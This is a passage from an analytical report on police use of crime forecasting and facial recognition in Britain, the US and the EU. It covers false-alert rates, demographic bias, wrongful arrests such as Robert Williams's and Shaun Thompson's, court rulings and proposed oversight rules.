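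To test for bias, the developers compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the hot spots with arrests on days when analysts did, and found no significant racial difference. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial didn't examine where patrols would end up after long-term use of the algorithm. It also can't show that the analysts' choices were fair.

### Forecasting in Britain

British police forecast crime on a larger scale than most residents probably realise. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 UK forces had used tools that forecast crime by place and 11 had used tools that predict what individuals will do. Amnesty wants both kinds banned, arguing that they repeat the racial bias in police records. The count shows little about how well the tools work, and some of the 32 forces may have used little more than a map of past crime.

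In August 2025 the UK government announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales, with an initial £4 million, prototypes due by April 2026 and a working system by 2030. The map is supposed to use data from the police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. It would therefore combine forecasts about places with forecasts about people. The map could mark a square as high risk because of who lives there, and their neighbours would also get the extra patrols.

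In Jorgensen and colleagues' workshop, 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in small groups. All three groups that rated hot spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four that rated the profiling of individuals called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to how the police might carry it out. The EU already bans some predictions of this kind. Three groups called predicting who will become a victim, which was Chicago's original purpose, a medium risk, and two called it unacceptable. The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of a police plan to reduce racial disparities, so the ratings don't represent the public or the police as a whole.

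Police forces in Britain don't have to publish what software they use. They can describe their algorithms on the government's standard form for public bodies, but they had published only two such records by 2025. Ministers have promised a register of police AI, from which residents could learn whether their force makes forecasts. Residents would also need the maps and patrol logs to find out whether officers had come to their street because of a forecast.

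## Facial recognition, wrongful matches and the chance to contest them

Someone wrongly matched by facial recognition can at least try to prove who they are. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, had a copy of his passport photograph on his phone when officers stopped him near London Bridge in 2024, but they still threatened to arrest him before letting him go.

### From the camera to the stop

Suppose Ruth walks past a police camera van. The software converts her face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of people on the watchlist. If no similarity score reaches the threshold, which the Metropolitan Police has set at 0.64 since July 2024, the software deletes her template and blurs her face on the officers' screens.

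If a score does reach the threshold, the officers get an alert and compare the two pictures. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment, sets out the force's policy on what should happen next. Officers must consider whether something other than a true match, such as conditions at the scene, might have set off the alert. They must not approach people automatically, though they should normally speak to the person unless the comparison rules out a match. They should not treat an alert on its own as grounds for arrest, search or detention.

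Ruth may not have known about the cameras. The policy requires signs outside the area they cover, but Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, says that outside some stations and shopping centres people are already in range by the time they can read the sign. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology.

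### Two error rates

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and got ten false alerts, according to *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's summary of its latest annual report. The force puts the false alert rate at 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000 faces.

That is the risk to an ordinary passer-by, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. POST counted 2,077 alerts for 2024–25, so about one in 208 (0.5%) was false.

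This share depends on how many wanted people happen to walk past. Let *w* be the proportion of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *t* the chance that the software flags one of them, and *f* the chance that it flags anyone else. Then

share of alerts that are false = f(1 − w) / [f(1 − w) + tw]

If *w* is close to zero, nearly every alert is false, however small *f* is. A British Transport Police pilot at London stations came close to this extreme, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The table compares the pilot with the Metropolitan Police's annual figures and with the fixed cameras in Croydon. The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

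| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 1 in 470,000 | At most about 0.6% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

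Passers-by at a station faced about the same risk of a false alert as those elsewhere in London, but the software flagged only one person there, and that match was wrong. If correct alerts had been as common as in the Metropolitan Police's deployments, there would have been about 230 of them.

Both rates count only mistakes about identity. Garbett reports that officers stopped 925 people in 2025 because of the cameras and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. The force counted only 12 false alerts between January and early October that year, so the software must have identified nearly all of the 925 correctly. Some were probably offenders keeping to their court conditions. Others may have been on the list by mistake or for too long, and those errors would not appear in any published accuracy figure.

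### Lower thresholds and longer watchlists

With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people on the watchlist but flags more people who only resemble them. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.60 until June 2024 and raised it to 0.64 in two steps that July. From 1 January to 10 September 2024, mostly at the lower setting, the software produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false.

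At that rate, three million faces would have produced about 90 false alerts instead of ten. If the number of correct alerts had stayed the same, about 4% of all alerts would have been false instead of 0.5%. The actual increase in this share would be a little smaller, because a lower threshold also finds wanted people whom a stricter one misses. The overall alert rate fell from about one in 700 faces in the earlier period to one in 1,400 in the later one, so the stricter setting may have missed some wanted people. But the force also changed its locations and watchlists, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the threshold.

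A longer watchlist, like a lower threshold, leads to more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the force's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.60. About one in 60,000 people who weren't on the watchlist set off a false alert when it held 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 did when it held 10,000, because the software had ten times as many faces to confuse each person with. The force's lists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, and Garbett found that nearly every list was longer than the one before.

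The street figures are much better than the test results, although the street watchlists were at least as long. The higher threshold used from July 2024 explains part of the gap. Some false alerts may also have gone uncounted, since officers can't easily classify an alert for someone they lost in the crowd.

### Accuracy by demographic group

The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or gender in the Metropolitan Police's software at a match threshold of 0.60, and nobody challenged this finding in court. But the tests produced few errors, which makes differences between groups hard to detect.

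The same problem affects the ten false alerts in the annual report, eight of which were for black people. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is very small, but the claim about significance is hard to accept without knowing what the force compared. If a third of the people scanned had been black, the chance of eight or more black people among ten random errors would have been about one in 300. If half had been black, it would have been about one in 18. About one in seven Londoners is black, although the force has used the cameras more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations.

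Even with software that is equally accurate for everyone, a black passer-by is more likely to set off a false alert if black people are over-represented on the watchlist, because they resemble more of the faces on it. The algorithm would not be at fault, but that would make no difference to the person whom the police stop. Essex Police paused its live deployments because of such risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

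The broadest comparison comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose tests the Metropolitan Police cites as evidence that its software performs well. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms. When judging whether two pictures showed the same person, many made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others, though some of the most accurate algorithms did much better. Software has improved since, so those numbers are a poor guide to current tools. But because algorithms differ greatly, a force still has to test the product it uses at the setting it uses.

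The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers the December 2025 results of the NPL's tests of the Cognitec algorithm, which police forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The tests measured how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database still produced a match. At a lower setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database.

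The threshold matters so much because the algorithm probably gives higher scores to photos of two different black people than to photos of two different white people. A strict threshold is above nearly all of these scores, so it produces few false matches for anyone. If the police lower it, most of the new false matches affect black and Asian people.

The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects. According to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with possible matches from 56% to 14%, and officials refused to say which setting forces were now using. Emily Keaney,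 a deputy information commissioner, complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had only just learned of the bias. The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes the NPL's tests of software from another company, Idemia, for a planned national matching service.

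A wrong match in this database doesn't lead straight to an arrest, because an operator and an investigator look at the pictures first. People also reviewed the matches in Detroit, and police there still made wrongful arrests.

### Robert Williams

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police ran a facial recognition search on blurry surveillance images, and it flagged the driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, a black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills. A detective put the photograph in a line-up. A security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft picked Williams out, and a magistrate approved an arrest warrant.

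In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded detention centre, where he slept on a cement floor, according to Metro Times. Williams says he held the surveillance picture beside his face during questioning to show the detectives it wasn't him. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). He later sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The suit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition and no training for its officers, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

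The two sides settled in June 2024. Detroit paid $300,000 and did not admit liability, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also binds the police to a new policy and to forms on which examiners and investigators document each search. The police may not arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or put someone in a line-up because of a match without independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The ACLU of Michigan adds that officers must learn that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often. The police must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

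The line-up rule addresses the main flaw in the case. The software had searched for the face most like the thief's, so a witness who compared that face with a few others was likely to choose it. The witness's choice therefore depended on the software's match, although the detective seemed to have two separate pieces of evidence. The audit is valuable because it may help people who never learned that software had picked them out.

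### Shaun Thompson

Thompson, a black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. On 23 February 2024 he was on his way home from a shift when live cameras near London Bridge station matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

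The officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that they inspected him for scars and tattoos and that he gave them several identity documents. It says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, while the group's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says almost 30. The officers let him go after checking his brother's police record and seeing the passport photograph.

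In May 2024 Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to review the force's policy. Within two weeks the force asked for a pause to revise the policy, accepting that parts of it were unclear. The new version, published that September, removed broad groups such as the associates of wanted people from the watchlists. Thompson settled the original claim in December, after he and Carlo had challenged the new policy.

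The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras. Human rights law requires rules clear enough for people to foresee how the police will use a power, and the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's rules inadequate in 2020. Judges Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows live recognition only at hot spots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, or when specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a location. The judges found these limits adequate and noted that the claimants' lawyer had not identified any particular missing safeguard.

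Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also stresses that the case left many questions open. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges heard only a limited argument about discrimination. They also did not decide whether officers should have treated Thompson as they did, because he had settled that part of the case. Big Brother Watch is raising money for an appeal.

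### Arrests since 2025

Wrongful arrests have continued. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman, after a facial recognition search produced his photograph and she picked him out of a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she described. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Detroit's line-up rule, which doesn't apply in New York, would have prevented this.

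In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. A retrospective facial recognition search had matched him with CCTV footage, and police held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, said the arrest was based on an officer's comparison of the images. In June, Big Brother Watch cited a wrongful arrest that followed a match when it urged the Metropolitan Police to wait for legislation, according to SC Media.

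We can't infer from these cases how common such arrests are, because the public hears of one only if the person arrested finds out that software was involved and then tells a lawyer or a journalist.

### What it takes to contest a match

To contest a match, a person needs notice, reasons, access to the evidence, a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and a remedy. The table shows to what extent Robert Williams and Thompson had each of these.

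| Step | What the person needs | Robert Williams | Shaun Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that software has picked him out | None until his arrest, more than a year after the theft | At once, because officers stopped him |
| Reasons | To know whom the police take him for, and why | None before his arrest, and the magistrate got an incomplete account | A resemblance to his brother, which the officers themselves doubted |
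| Match evidence | To see both pictures and the strength of the match | Saw surveillance pictures only in custody | Officers compared the pictures, and he had to rely on his documents |
| Reviewer | Someone who is not committed to the match and can reverse it | A magistrate, who lacked important facts | Only the officers at the scene |
| Remedy | Release, correction and compensation | $300,000 and new rules, over four years later | A settlement ten months later |

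Robert Williams's case failed at each of the first four steps, and he got a remedy only by suing. Thompson's failed mainly at the fourth. He could produce good evidence, but nobody independent was there to judge it, and the officers kept asking for more.

If an officer tells a man only that his facial recognition match scored 0.66, the man has nothing to argue with. Seeing the two photographs would let him point out that the other man has a scar or is ten years younger.

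Most people who want to complain about a stop would struggle to get as far as Thompson did. When Garbett asked whether people stopped because of live facial recognition could have a record of it, for instance to explain being late for work, the mayor replied that the police don't have to make one. Without a record, a person may not be able to prove that the stop happened. Williams and Thompson also both had the support of a campaign group.

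Compensation doesn't prevent another mistake either. Thompson still looks like his brother, so the cameras could flag him again if his brother were on another watchlist. The police could avoid this by adding a note about Thompson to his brother's entry, but they would then be keeping information about an innocent man to protect him from their own software, so he should probably be able to choose whether they add it.

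### The stop itself, and the officer who decides

Thompson's stop was poor by the four elements of procedural justice. He could speak, but what he said and showed the officers seems to have counted for little. The software was neutral in one sense, because it applied the same threshold to him as to everybody else, but once the officers doubted the match, neutrality required them to tell him what evidence would settle it. The threat of arrest and the search for scars and tattoos were hardly respectful. The officers may have had good motives, since they were looking for a man accused of badly injuring Thompson, but he would have found that hard to believe while they were threatening to arrest him.

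An officer could have handled the stop much better in a few minutes by showing Thompson both pictures, admitting that the software had probably confused him with someone else, checking the passport photograph and apologising. The police spoke to six people after false alerts in the year covered by the annual report, and each conversation lasted under five minutes. But Thompson was entitled to object even to a polite stop, because he had done nothing to cause it.

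The police reply that the software only makes a suggestion. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says that "technology never replaces professional judgement" and that trained officers assess each alert. There is some evidence for this. Officers did not stop four of the ten people with false alerts, and none of the ten was arrested. But we can't tell whether officers spotted those four errors or lost the people in the crowd. We would also need to know how many correct alerts they dismissed.

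The officer's judgment is also less independent than it sounds. The software picks people because they look like someone on the list, so an officer who compares the two faces will often see the same likeness. In Thompson's case, the man on the list was his brother. In Detroit, the detective, the contractor and the magistrate each made a decision that relied on what had come before. Choudhury's case is the most awkward for the police, because they defended the arrest by saying that an officer had looked at the pictures and agreed with the software.

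Even an officer's good judgment doesn't give the person he stops a way to challenge it. It does make the officer responsible for the decision, and he could write down why he believed the match and give that person a copy, though officers in London don't have to.

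## What accountability and oversight would have to include

Two arguments support making officers give people a written explanation of a match. If procedural justice research is right, people who get an explanation will think better of the police. Anyone officers stop because of software also has a right to an explanation, whatever they think of the police afterwards. Both arguments support many of the same rules, but only the argument from rights would still apply if everyone were already content with the police.

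### From the theory to rules

The table lists rules for police technology based on the four elements of procedural justice and on bounded authority. For each rule, the last column gives a weaker measure that could easily be mistaken for it.

| Part of the theory | Rule that follows | Weaker measure that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Hold a hearing and a vote of elected representatives before buying the tool | A consultation after the vans are on order |
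| Neutrality | Publish independent tests by race, sex and age at the setting the force uses, and wait until the tool passes | The supplier's overall accuracy figure |
| Respect | Put signs where people can still turn round, and give everyone officers stop a written record | A sign inside the cameras' range |
| Trustworthy motives | Search only for purposes fixed in law, log every search and punish misuse | A promise to use the tool responsibly |
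| Bounded authority | Keep the tool out of some places and use it only for some offences | A policy that lets officers go wherever wanted people might be |

Police forces would need to publish how often their software misses people in each group, as well as how often it gives false alerts. Jorgensen and colleagues describe the study that led Essex Police to pause its cameras in March 2026. At a threshold strict enough to prevent false matches of black people, the software missed a larger share of the wanted people who were not black, so black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught than others on it. Publishing only the false alerts would have hidden this difference.

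A sign about the cameras gives people a choice only if they can act on it. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, asked the government to drop a clause in its Crime and Policing Bill that would make it an offence to conceal one's identity at protests. Wherever that offence applies, someone who sees the sign can avoid the cameras only by staying away.

Nobody can see an officer's motives, so oversight has to rely partly on logs. If an officer uses plate readers to follow a former partner, the log should show his name, the time and the reason he gave. British data protection law already requires the police to keep records of this kind for their automated systems, but the records protect people only if someone outside the officer's team reads them.

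### Rules that would hold even if everybody were content

The main British authority on police facial recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which the force lost in the Court of Appeal. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came within range of the force's cameras while shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He wasn't on the watchlist either time.

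The judges found three breaches of the law. Under human rights law, the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, which could include anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence. Under data protection law, the force's impact assessment wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's right to privacy. Under equality law, the force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier wouldn't reveal its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges thought understandable, but they held that this did not excuse the force from checking for bias.

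The force lost on bias because it hadn't checked the software for it, though nobody had proved that the software was biased. Limits on watchlists and locations, honest impact assessments and checks for bias would therefore remain legal duties even if every resident of Cardiff supported the cameras. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* cites the ruling in its case for clearer legislation.

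However, the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They found that its effect on him was slight, and refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. This makes it hard for any passer-by to show that mass scanning is disproportionate, since the effect on each person is slight. The High Court's decision in April 2026 also showed that a force can meet the legal standard by writing tighter rules for itself.

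Human rights law therefore sets a fairly low minimum. Neither ruling requires a force to hold a public vote, get a judge's permission or use the cameras only for serious crime. The case for a vote is mainly democratic, and it is weaker if most people are content, though those whom officers stop would still have good reason to want a hearing. People deserve courtesy from officers whether or not it improves the force's ratings. Only the case for publicity depends completely on public opinion, because a campaign to win trust would have no point if everyone already trusted the police.

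### What British forces must do, and what ministers have promised

The ICO audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and publicised its findings in August. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance varied between the forces and that the ICO wanted significant improvements. The ICO recommended oversight by senior staff, better training, clear records of where images come from and who receives them, deletion of images no longer needed, and checks on accuracy and bias.

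The forces complied better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches. This is a concern because the matches that led to the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams, Trevis Williams and Alvi Choudhury all came from retrospective searches. Those searches take place in an office, without the signs and campaigners that surround a live camera van in the high street.

The government's November 2026 plans include a specific law, a code of practice, a watchdog and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The watchdog would replace several existing roles, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The law would make clear that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the Home Office explains as using the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area.

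A rule that let police scan wherever an officer reasonably believed a wanted person might appear would rule out little. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists have held more than 10,000 people, and an officer could reasonably believe that one of them might walk through almost any busy place in London. The rail police presumably believed the same before they scanned more than 330,000 people without finding anyone they wanted. A stronger rule would require specific intelligence about a place, and would make a force leave if its cameras kept finding nobody on the watchlist.

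A promise to test algorithms must also set out what happens when one fails. Forces can start using the replacement for the biased Police National Database algorithm only "from next year", meaning 2027, more than a year after the test results came out. The announcement includes no instruction to stop searching in the meantime.

In his statement of 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. This matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. He also asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each tool works and is acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, had already called for a "meaningful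 regulatory regime". According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), he thinks the government still hasn't defined the new body's power to audit the police.

The worry about resources is reasonable. The biometrics half of Webster's post had been vacant for just under a year before he took it up in November 2025, as Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports, and police forces kept scanning faces during that time.

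Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) calls for someone outside the police to authorise deployments in advance. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) would require this for higher-risk deployments and create a single route for complaints and redress. The government's announcement mentions neither idea. Under its plan, the police would still decide on deployments and the watchdog would check them afterwards.

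### The EU's list of offences

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the police to get approval in advance to use live facial recognition in public places, and allows it for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, such as murder, rape, and armed or organised robbery.

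If Des lived in Lyon, the police could use the cameras to find the man who robbed his mother only if the robbery was armed or organised, and only if France had passed a law allowing this. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve the search first. In an emergency the police could start at once, but they would have to request approval within 24 hours, and if it was refused, they would have to stop the search and delete the data.

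Retrospective searches have looser rules. The police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a suspect, which is what Detroit's police were attempting when the software picked out Robert Williams. The Act also bans predictions that someone will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Chicago's list might have escaped that ban, because police headquarters added its own intelligence to the scores.

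The bans have applied since February 2025. Duties on high-risk systems, which include the rules on retrospective searches, were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until December 2027. Muncaster says the Act largely prohibits live use by the police, while critics cited by Jorgensen and colleagues think its exceptions are broad enough to permit many of the practices it appears to restrict. Which description is fairer will depend on how often judges refuse police requests for live use.

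### A purpose that keeps growing

Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in Britain, isn't a police force but works with the police on live facial recognition. It is a good test of purpose limits because it publishes its rules and has changed them quickly.

In November 2025, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document V1.0* covered a time-limited trial at one port. By February 2026, the department's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* covered a "port or ports", where officers would look for people returning in breach of a deportation order or wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. Its *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* called the cameras a "precision tactic". That same week, officers tried them at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition in Immigration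 Enforcement*.

In October, Home Office documents extended the cameras to administrative immigration enforcement (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026). Administrative enforcement can affect people not suspected of a crime. The new rules include safeguards for watchlists and thresholds for accuracy (McConvey, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, 2026). By November the department was considering transport hubs and public events (IBTimes UK, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, 2026). News of the expansion broke on 4 November, the day the government announced its new safeguards for the police (Harkness, *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, 2026).

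Each of these steps may be lawful, and the Home Office deserves some credit for publishing its rules, which makes the changes much easier to trace. But in a year the plans grew from an experiment at one port to possible use at stations and public events. A purpose limit constrains an agency only if someone else has to agree to changes, and here the department that wanted to use the cameras also wrote the limits on them, so it could rewrite them whenever they got in the way.

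Public support doesn't automatically carry over to the new purpose either. Ipsos asked people about vans that would "identify wanted criminals". Some of those who approved might also approve of scanning a station for people whose only problem is their immigration status, but Ipsos didn't ask them about that.

A new purpose also brings new kinds of error. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in official records could lead to the cameras flagging the wrong people. The software might recognise a woman correctly while her record wrongly shows that she has no right to stay, and a test of facial recognition accuracy would not reveal that mistake.

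Parliament can't vote on every deployment, but it could list the permitted purposes in the Act and require a vote to add more. The same rule would cover images collected for other purposes. JUSTICE objected to a clause giving the police access to British drivers' licence photographs, and Robert Williams's wrongful arrest began with a licence photograph. The new bill will also have to settle whether administrative immigration enforcement counts as law enforcement, because if it doesn't, the new rules might not apply to it.

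### An officer who checks the software

Nearly every proposal includes a person who checks the software's output, which works only if that person is willing and able to disagree with it. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 1,019 Americans who had worked in law enforcement or the law.

In the first, participants read descriptions of defendants, based on real records from Florida, and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate, which the researchers attributed at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like themselves. The estimate was the same whatever its supposed source. Participants could then change their answers, and the researchers calculated how much weight they had given the advice:

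weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who began at 40%, saw advice of 60% and moved to 50% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. Most participants (79%) gave the advice a weight below 0.5, meaning they relied more on their own judgment. But they gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, participants ended only about one point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

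Participants' comments about algorithms were a poor guide to their behaviour. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing an estimate to match the algorithm's exactly. Another called algorithms good but ignored the advice. Comments about the algorithm were slightly more positive on average than comments about the judge or the survey, so the scepticism wasn't specific to algorithms.

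The second experiment is closer to policing. When deciding whether to issue a warrant after a facial recognition match, participants relied on algorithms more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In the third experiment, on sentencing, participants gave an algorithm about as much weight as they gave a judge, but less than they gave a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer.

These professionals resemble Des, who doubts the police but still wants their cameras. A force therefore can't show that its reviewers are independent by reporting that they are sceptical of the software. But the experiments don't show that people follow bad advice. An algorithm may well deserve more weight than an anonymous tip, and participants' mistakes put no real defendant at risk.

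The first experiment may also overstate how independently police officers review the software's output. Participants had to commit to an estimate before they saw the advice, while an officer with a live alert starts with two faces that the software has already rated as similar. Forces could copy the experiment's procedure in retrospective searches by having examiners record an opinion of each candidate before they see the scores.

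Reviewers can improve on software when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a study which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between black and white children in the share of cases pursued. Staff reduced the gap to 9% by looking at each family's situation and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. An officer comparing two photographs in the street has much less information.

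Participants in Jorgensen and colleagues' workshop complained that people propose human oversight without explaining how it would work. A useful rule on human review would give reviewers evidence besides the algorithm's match, enough time to consider it, and permission to reject the match. The police force would publish how often reviewers reject correct and incorrect matches. Managers could also plant false matches to see which reviewers notice them, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

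### Consultation that changes nothing

That workshop shows what people can contribute when asked properly. The three groups that rated live facial recognition all called it a medium risk. They wanted the police to use it only for crimes that do serious harm, not for offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted forces to check watchlists for bias and to be open about who is on them, where the cameras go and what the results are. The government's announcement in November included bias tests for the software, but no limit on which offences it could be used for.

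Some community representatives at the workshop were conscious of how little they knew about AI, and the organisers had to encourage them to speak. Many of the police officers knew about as little but needed less encouragement. A force that simply opens a meeting to questions may therefore hear mostly from the police. The workshop also had no power to make any force follow its advice.

Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation without power can do harm, because the agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people. They studied 22 documents about three American systems and concluded that officials record contributions that fit their forms, such as attendance and comments on design, and leave out objections to having the system at all. Allegheny County said it had consulted the community about its tool at six meetings. The people it named were mostly staff, service providers, advocacy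 groups and a judge, and did not include the families the tool would score.

Detroit's police signed their facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Three years later the council voted to renew it, after campaigners opposed it at several hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the campaigners, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a council member, replied in effect that victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena say that the record reduced Petty's objection to a preference that other people's preferences could outweigh.

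This criticism seems only half right. Elected councillors heard the objection and voted against it, in a city where many residents wanted the cameras, so the objectors lost a vote rather than being ignored. Pandey and Saxena also chose their three cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so the cases can't show how often objections succeed. The 2017 contract supports the criticism much better, because the police had already been using the system for years by the time the council heard from the public.

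Detroit addressed that fault in 2021 with an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. But the police can deploy it without the vote in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and approval then takes place in closed session. Petty immediately recognized that they could extend an emergency repeatedly.

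Oakland, California, has a stronger rule. Before approving a technology, the city council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. In practice, the commission is limited because its nine members are volunteers without full-time staff. Secure Justice also sued the city, alleging that officials had failed to give the commission documents it had requested.

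The British consultation received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes, and the Home Office said it did not treat them as representative of public opinion. That is statistically correct, but an objection can be right without being representative, and one careful email about a gap in the law may be more useful than a thousand tick-box responses.

### Who can stop a deployment

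One way to tell whether a safeguard constrains the police or only reassures the public is to look at who can use it to stop a deployment, what evidence they need, and whether anyone has ever done so.

| Safeguard | Who can stop a deployment | On what evidence | Whether anyone has |
|---|---|---|---|
| English courts | A judge, if somebody sues | A breach of human rights, equality or data protection law | The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 |
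| A force's own tests | Its chief officers | Whatever the tests find | Essex Police paused its cameras in March 2026 |
| ICO | The regulator, by enforcement notice | A breach of data protection law | Apparently never for a police force's live cameras |
| Planned British watchdog | A judge, if the watchdog asks for an injunction | Failure to comply with regulations, "in extreme cases" | Not yet possible |
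| EU AI Act | A judge or independent authority, before each use | A police request that doesn't meet the conditions | Annual reports should show how many requests fail |
| Detroit's ordinance | The city council, except in emergencies | A public hearing | The council renewed facial recognition in 2020, before the ordinance |
| Oakland's ordinance | The city council | The commission's advice, and the costs and benefits | The council banned facial recognition in 2019 |

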